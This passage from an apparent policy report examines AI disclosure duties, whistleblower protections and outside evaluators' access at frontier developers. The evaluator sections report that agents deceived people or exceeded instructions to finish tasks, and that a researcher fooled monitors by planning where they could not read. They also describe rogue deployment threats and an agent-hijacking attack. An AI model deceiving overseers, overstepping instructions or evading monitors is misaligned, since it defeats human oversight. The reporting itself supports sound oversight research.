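| Drinking-water reports | Suppliers' tests | Federal limits on contaminants | About a third fewer health violations |
| Mine-safety records | Federal inspectors | Federal safety rules | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
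| Toxic releases | Factories' estimates | None for toxic releases as such | Large reported fall; cause and accuracy disputed |
| California's AI law | Developers' assessments | None; developers set their own thresholds | Too early to measure |

Readers learn much more when a water supplier reports breaking a limit set by others than when an AI developer reports staying below a danger threshold it set itself. The encouraging results for water and mines therefore support publishing inspectors' findings, or breaches of a common standard, more than publishing companies' descriptions of themselves.

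Standards are hard to write because frontier AI has no agreed unit of harm. Contaminants have concentrations and mines have injury rates, but nobody can add the risk of a stolen model to the risk of help with a biological weapon. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) article, Leslie himself warned against copying restaurant grades everywhere. His example was health insurance, where customers want different things and insurers might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria were poor. A single safety grade for AI developers would have both problems. Narrower measures would be more useful, such as the share of planted flaws that monitoring catches, provided an outsider chose the flaws.

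Severe AI accidents are also likely to be rare, which makes it hard to tell whether a duty has prevented any. In a working version of their restaurant paper, Ho and colleagues pointed out that a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, so even a well-designed study could miss a substantial effect. Suppose developers have an average of four serious incidents a year, independently of one another, and a new duty halves the rate. The following year would still have a one-in-seven chance of four or more incidents. If the duty did nothing, the chance of two or fewer would be almost one in four, and that would look like success. A reporting duty also reveals hidden incidents, so the count could rise while safety improved.

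The small number of frontier developers makes the effects of disclosure duties even harder to measure. Jin and Leslie had data on 13,544 restaurants, and Christensen and colleagues could compare the mines of 151 registered companies with other mines. Nobody can match five or six AI developers with similar companies that the law exempts. Studies of frontier AI will probably have to track particular practices inside each company, such as how often it delays a release after a bad test. But with only six companies, a journalist or regulator can read everything they publish.

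The mining result may transfer to AI better than it first appears. Anthropic has already listed existential risk in its share prospectus, and a duty to include outside auditors' findings in financial reports would show them to investors, who can affect the company's value. Investors might look closely at a finding that threatened a fine or a delayed product. They have less reason to care about harm to outsiders if the company would never have to pay for it, although the behaviour of the socially responsible funds suggests that some would care.

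Most people whom frontier AI could harm are more like water customers than diners, because they cannot protect themselves from other people's use of a model by cancelling their own subscriptions. Water suppliers improved even though their customers could not switch, so disclosure can work without competition for customers. But about half of those suppliers were publicly owned, and all were regulated. A private AI developer may have less to fear from public dissatisfaction when people cannot switch.

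*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 1976 proposal by Harvard and MIT scientists to combine DNA from different organisms in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The scientists explained their plans to a local review board at public meetings held twice a week, knowing that the city might ban the work completely. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, and the city later allowed the research under local rules that went beyond the federal ones.

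## Employees who dissent: legal protection and what happened to them

A disclosure duty covers only what its drafters thought to ask for. If part of a safety team believes a model is too dangerous to release, the company may not be required to disclose this, and the public will probably hear about it only if someone on the team speaks out. Whether anyone does depends partly on the consequences they would face.

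### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. This promise, called a non-disparagement agreement, goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

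William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, described the terms to a Senate committee that September. He testified that staff also had to agree to "not tell anybody that you'd signed this agreement", according to the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news organisation. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees who did not criticise OpenAI were satisfied or had signed the agreement.

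Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at nearly $2 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the provision, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise. The paper attributes this reversal to media coverage.

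A threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, so Altman's statement that OpenAI never acted on its threat is a limited defence. The law had little to do with the outcome, and a company that attracted less attention could have kept the same terms.

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, but the usefulness of that right depends on which disclosures the law protects.

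### The right to warn

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among them. Five of the thirteen still worked for one of the two companies, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

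1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, provided that trade secrets had appropriate protection.
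4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The first principle would have covered OpenAI's exit agreements. The fourth is much broader because it would protect people who reveal confidential information, not just those who express an opinion. The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, but did not say who would decide whether it was adequate.

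They wanted these commitments because ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. A factory worker can report a manager for breaking the law by falsifying safety records, but in 2024 no American law required an AI developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, so an engineer who thought the tests were inadequate had no violation to report.

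California's general whistleblower law protects employees of any company who tell a public body or a manager about a suspected violation of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. No federal law filled this gap. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees make them.

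SB 53 reduced the problem by making it illegal for large developers to break their own safety frameworks or make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report such violations to the authorities with protection from retaliation. When Saunders and Kokotajlo alleged that OpenAI had ignored its internal safety procedures in India, it was not clear that they were describing a crime or a regulatory breach. If a large developer skipped a step in its published framework today, its staff could report that as a violation of the law.

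### How SB 53 protects warnings about lawful dangers

SB 53 also protects some people who report a danger without alleging that anyone has broken the law. They must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk (text reproduced by FindLaw). The act's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so an employee who expects a model to kill thirty people does not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which can cover significant harm to one person.

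This protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody yet knows how many people that includes. The institute suggests it could be a few specialists or, on a broad reading, everyone with some responsibility for information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident.

The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts of the bill covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that legislators narrowed the definition of who was covered between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before they passed the bill. The California State Assembly described protections for employees and contractors in one analysis but mentioned only employees in another, where it said of the bill as a whole that several changes had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The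 bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the last changes, and his office said it could not name the people involved.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the case for narrower protection. He said that companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly. These concerns are a good reason to limit where people can take their information, but a poor reason to exclude contractors, since SB 53 would only have protected them for going to officials or managers, not to newspapers. Developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of faults, so the act may not protect the person who finds a dangerous one.

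SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that a catastrophe may happen, so the newspaper overstates its criticism when it lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. But an employee must judge whether more than 50 people are at risk, which is difficult when nobody has seen such an accident, and a cautious person may stay silent because she is unsure of the number.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any director the report accuses. This is close to the "uptake" that Longino thought criticism needed. An employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If the company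 discovers who she is and her fears had little basis, it could punish her for using the channel. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig would prefer the good-faith standard for reports generally.

### The federal bill and the European directive

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors of any American employer, not only frontier developers. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law, or an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report weak security that might let someone steal an advanced model, even if no theft had occurred.

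Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

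Its fate matters more because of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, which would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress did that without protecting whistleblowers, employees might no longer have state violations to report.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act. The Directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members as well as employees, and also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation at work. It defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules, so employees can also report conduct the rules don't explicitly prohibit.

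| | California | Federal bill (pending) | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee, for violations; only staff responsible for critical safety risks, for lawful dangers | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers of most kinds, contractors, applicants, shareholders and board members |
| What they can report | Violations of law; danger from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; weak security | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
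| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues; other public bodies for violations | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and some colleagues | The employer, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| Who must prove what | Employee shows that the report contributed to her punishment; employer must then prove it would have acted anyway | Similar to California | Employee shows that she reported and suffered harm; employer must then justify its action |
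| What a successful employee gets | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Her job back, double back pay, compensation and legal costs | National law decides, but must provide full compensation |

In California, the employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a factor in her punishment, while the employer has to prove its defence by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence". This helps an employee who has no access to her managers' messages. The state can fine a developer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so a large developer has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

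### An engineer who wants to tell a journalist

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco thinks her company should not release a new model, because it could help a criminal gang shut down hospital computers. The company has run every test it promised in its framework and published every document the law requires, so the release is lawful. Her managers have heard her objections and disagree, and she wants to tell a journalist.

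California's SB 53 does not list journalists among the people an employee can tell. It may not protect her even if she warns the attorney general that a gang could use a model for a cyberattack, because the law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI points out that attacks directed by people fall outside the definition however large they are.

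The federal bill would let her report the danger to a regulator or to Congress, but does not mention the press either. She might still reach the public through Congress, since a member could question the company at a hearing. But the bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, and the company might claim that she had revealed trade secrets. An existing federal law gives people immunity for passing trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and she does not suspect one.

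European law comes closest to protecting an engineer who wants to warn the public about inadequate safeguards. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she can often say that she is reporting a breach. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, she can go public if she has told the authorities and they take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. But member states apply these rules through their own laws, and an engineer with a Californian contract probably could not rely on them.

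An employee of a model provider could use the European AI Office's whistleblower tool, which is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider. According to Help Net Security, she could write in any EU language through a secure inbox, track her report and answer questions without giving her name. Members of the public who use the office's complaints tool must identify themselves. Anonymity would protect her less if only four people had seen the test results she reported, because the company could guess the source.

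Most American employers can dismiss staff for criticising them unless a specific protection applies. An employee who speaks to a journalist without one might try to stay anonymous or hope that bad publicity deters the company from punishing her.

Companies have reasonable objections to protecting leaks. A journalist may not know which details of a safeguard would help an attacker, and competitors can also read what is published. The employee who leaks may be mistaken, or may not know about a check that another team has run. A company that fears leaks might also tell fewer employees about a model, which would leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

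These objections support an employee going to a public body first, but they don't justify leaving her with nowhere else to go if that body does nothing. The Institute for Law & AI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, so the office could receive a well-founded warning about a lawful release and be unable to act on it.

American legislators could combine the federal bill's test of danger with the European sequence. An employee would tell a public body first, and could go to the press if that body gave no reasoned answer by a deadline, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. This would be close to the fourth principle of the 2024 letter. But a model may be on sale within days, so employees might have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. Courts would then have to decide whether a harm is imminent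 when the release is next week but the first attack may be a year away.

### Thirty whistleblowers

The history of AI dissent is short, so Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from Wikipedia's lists of notable whistleblowers and those of the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, including intelligence, energy and finance. For each case, Beri usually spent one and a half to three hours reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

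Beri and Baker found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation. They give a range because in some cases they could not find out whether retaliation had occurred. The most common forms were harassment and unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, but helped the careers of at least 17 per cent.

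At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to act partly for moral reasons. Because whistleblowers have a motive to describe themselves this way, the researchers compared several accounts of each case and considered what the person stood to gain. They also found signs of a grudge in at least a third of cases. A person can have both motives, and someone with a grudge may still be right about the danger, so a company cannot refute a warning by showing that the whistleblower was angry.

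Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent had done so by their last report. Many had evidently tried reporting internally without success. This supports requiring companies to answer internal reports, but also suggests that this requirement will not be enough.

The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. The lists contain famous people who succeeded in drawing attention to wrongdoing, not those whose managers talked them out of reporting or whose reports nobody read. Only 13 per cent of the sample sought anonymity, compared with six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter, probably because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

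This could distort the retaliation figure in either direction. Harsh treatment is more newsworthy, which would push the figure up, but retaliation that silences people early leaves no case to find, which would push it down. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points in either direction. The study is good evidence that retaliation against prominent whistleblowers is common, but it can't be used to estimate an AI engineer's chances of facing it.

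An older study with a better-defined sample found something similar. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the identified employees who had exposed a fraud, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities. This figure is based on the employees' own allegations, and it too concerns cases that became public.

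### Whether to pay whistleblowers

Protection from retaliation is meant to leave whistleblowers no worse off than if they had said nothing. Some laws also reward them. When a whistleblower's information leads to a large penalty, the SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. The False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered.

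Dyck and his co-authors used the False Claims Act to test whether financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees who expose fraud there can often claim a reward under the Act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of health-care frauds, compared with 14 per cent of frauds in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

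Beri and Baker found financial motives in only 27 per cent of their cases. This is weak evidence against rewards, because only four of the 30 people had used a legal process that could have paid them. A review of experiments they cite found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

One objection to paying whistleblowers is that people who would have reported for moral reasons may come to see reporting as a transaction. Beri and Baker say the experimental evidence on this conflicts. They mention a study of 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, which found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled them to a share of the proceeds. But the study covered only people who had come forward, so it cannot show how many others the prospect of money put off.

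Rewards may also attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that a false tip does little harm if the office recognises it as false, but checking tips takes staff. Critics of the SEC programme already consider its 30 to 50 employees too few. An AI office would also have to tell real dangers from imagined ones, which is often harder than tracing money.

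A more basic problem for frontier AI is that a reward set as a share of a fine requires a fine. Thirty per cent of California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. If the release was lawful, there would be no penalty to share. Beri and Baker want bigger penalties and probably a higher percentage, which could encourage staff to report a company that breaks the law. Those changes would not help an engineer who thinks the law permits something dangerous. She would benefit more from a guarantee that she could keep her equity. The federal bill offers no rewards, but it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" and prohibits contracts that waive its protections. An employer that took away vested equity because a former employee had made a protected report would probably break the rule against discrimination.

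### Open letters, resignations and disputed dismissals

Many employees who disagree with their company want to state an opinion rather than reveal a secret document, and doing so is less risky if colleagues join them. The 2024 letter and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 were both examples of open collective dissent. A company can treat one person's objection as a personal quarrel, but this is harder with a long list of names. The public learns from such a letter that informed people are worried, but usually cannot check whether their reasons are good.

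American labour law protects most non-managerial employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they talk to the press. It generally does not protect them when they campaign about a product's danger to other people. A group of employees complaining about exhausting hours on the safety team might therefore have more protection than a group complaining that the model was unsafe.

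An employer can't dismiss someone who has already resigned, but it can still enforce an exit agreement. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said he was leaving partly because those developing AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that alarm about AI grew after his statement, while Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of safety precautions and send in government auditors. Coxon was free to tell the public what he thought his colleagues believed, but someone who resigns also loses access to new evidence, and what they know is soon out of date in an industry that releases several models a year.

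Dismissals are harder to interpret, because the two sides usually disagree about the reason. In 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead its work on AI ethics. She had protested about the departure of her colleague Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote a paper critical of large language models. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files outside the company. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

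A recent case at OpenAI is just as hard to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, write that the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and was due to sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

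The timing is suspicious but is weak evidence of retaliation, because safety staff raise objections as part of their job, and a dismissal for any reason will often come soon after an objection. The company owns the documents that could settle the matter, such as the complaint against her and her managers' messages.

The rules on proof are meant for this kind of dispute. If a law protected her objections, she would have to show that they contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 probably would not protect them, because few child-safety concerns involve a catastrophe as the law defines it. The federal bill might, if a court accepted that she had warned her managers of a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would also let her go to court even if her contract required private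 arbitration, so the public might see the evidence for both accounts.

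## Access and protection for outside researchers, evaluators and critics

Outside researchers can look for problems before an employee becomes worried enough to risk her job by exposing them. But what these researchers find depends on what the developer lets them use, and those who look without the developer's permission may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

### What each level of access lets an outsider check

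Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a model trying to hide its actions. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot test this, because the monitoring runs inside the company and the model may not be released. She could test part of the claim with access to the unreleased model, and most of it if she could also attack the monitoring system and question the engineers who run it.

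| Access to | What an outsider can check | What she still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether a released model's safeguards withstand a user's attempts to get past them | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A research interface, with safeguards removed or reasoning visible | What the model is capable of, and how it reached its answers | Whether the company has a more dangerous model |
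| Internal models | Whether unreleased models are more capable or behave worse | How the company uses and supervises them |
| Documents and data | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether staff follow the procedures described |
| Staff and working systems | Whether safeguards work in practice, and what staff think of them | Anything the company has put off limits |

METR (2026) had the second kind of access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of the test.

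Documents can reveal problems that no test of a model would. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought a survey of how staff used the model was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about risk. Readers with only the public version of Anthropic's August report could not have known that it "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up. METR found this after seeing both the public and private versions, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

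Testing a working system requires more trust. After METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They too found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Even this much access cannot guarantee that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings.

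### METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and see unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR investigated whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The investigation, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covered what the agents could do, what they might try and whether anyone would stop them.

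METR measured the agents' ability with six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR then studied incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

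The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, but he planned his attacks in notes that the monitors did not read. If they had read the notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. METR judged that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, because a model usually has to plan a difficult attack in its chain of thought, which monitors can read.

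METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR, describes a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to METR's announcement as copied in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A joint report probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, since none had to face criticism alone. But readers need to know which company has the weakest monitoring, and METR does not name it in its summary.

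### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

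Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists what they are not allowed to see: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what the company removed.

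Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it is paying directly for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

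OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training. Transluce is checking OpenAI's safety tests and plans a 2027 study of how the company uses the results in release decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). The 2027 study could be the most useful to the public, because good tests make no difference if managers ignore the results.

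Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators may ask to speak to more people.

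The most worrying restriction concerns what employees say. Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This protects the company from gossip but works badly for dissent. If two members of a safety team told Apollo that a risk assessment was too optimistic, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

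Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. SB 53 does not list evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report, though legislators could add them.

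Redaction can weaken outside review even when the company cooperates. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The public therefore has to take the estimate largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious if speed is itself the danger. He also said that this review was separate from the embedded programme, so it does not show how Anthropic will use its narrower right to redact there.

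### The ASPIRE criteria

GovAI's *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* sets out six requirements for effective external scrutiny, whose initials spell ASPIRE:

- **Access.** Evaluators need whichever models, documents and people bear on the claim they are checking.
- **Searching attitude.** They should look for problems nobody has listed, and persist when a first attempt fails. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example. Testers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.
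- **Proportionality to the risks.** The most dangerous models should receive the deepest scrutiny, and harmless ones should not use up evaluators' time.
- **Independence.** The developer should not be able to influence the findings by choosing, paying or punishing the evaluator.
- **Resources.** Evaluators need money, time and computing power.
- **Expertise.** A team needs people who understand the particular danger, which may be biology or security as well as machine learning.

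METR probably has enough money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but independence is harder to secure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for this work. However, companies give METR access and free use of their models, so it depends on their goodwill, much as the UK AI Security Institute does. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who examines them.

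These requirements can conflict. Deeper access gives evaluators more secrets that could leak. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and one proposal would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would leave fewer people able to compare companies in a field that already has few experts.

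### Access as a favour and access as a right

No American law requires a developer to give any of these evaluators access. A contract gives an evaluator some rights, such as METR's right to publish, but the company decides which evaluators to offer a contract and what it covers.

If access were a right, a developer would have to justify a refusal to someone outside the company. It could not drop an evaluator over an embarrassing report or choose a more agreeable evaluator instead, and researchers could study questions that the company would never have suggested. But somebody would have to decide who qualifies, because competitors and foreign spies would also want access. Companies might also stop sharing more than the law requires.

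The EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators some access. Companies that sign it generally commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. The company still chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

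Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets a national regulator, rather than the company, decide whether researchers get access to internal data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The data must help them study systemic risks in the EU or how platforms reduce those risks. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes on the ground that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept the changes.

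A separate part of Article 40 gives qualified researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. American AI evaluators have no comparable legal backing.

Article 40 would reach few frontier models directly. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, so the law could apply to that service, but it was not designed to open unreleased models to testing. Its procedure would still be worth copying. A regulator could approve researchers and their questions, and let them work on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility, so that the model never left the site. Trade secrets would then be grounds for changing the conditions of access rather than for automatically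 refusing it.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Anyone can buy an account and start testing, but developers' terms of service usually forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which safety testers need to try. The simplest penalty is to close the account. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films, and the company banned him.

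A researcher might also fear the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so breaking a website's rules alone usually does not violate it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy does not stop a company from suing, and it defines the research as work on security flaws, which may leave out someone testing whether a chatbot discriminates or helps with poisons. In 2024 US copyright officials refused to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' own rules.

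*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to make two promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing such work. Since a company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal from their prompts alone, an independent body such as a university could approve researchers beforehand, and suspended users could appeal.

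The proposal judges people by their conduct, including whether they report what they find and avoid harming users, so criminals could not gain protection merely by claiming to be researchers. It would not excuse anyone who used a flaw to commit a crime. A greater difficulty is who judges that conduct. Longpre and colleagues found that some existing promises let the company decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes those promises least reliable for the findings the company most dislikes.

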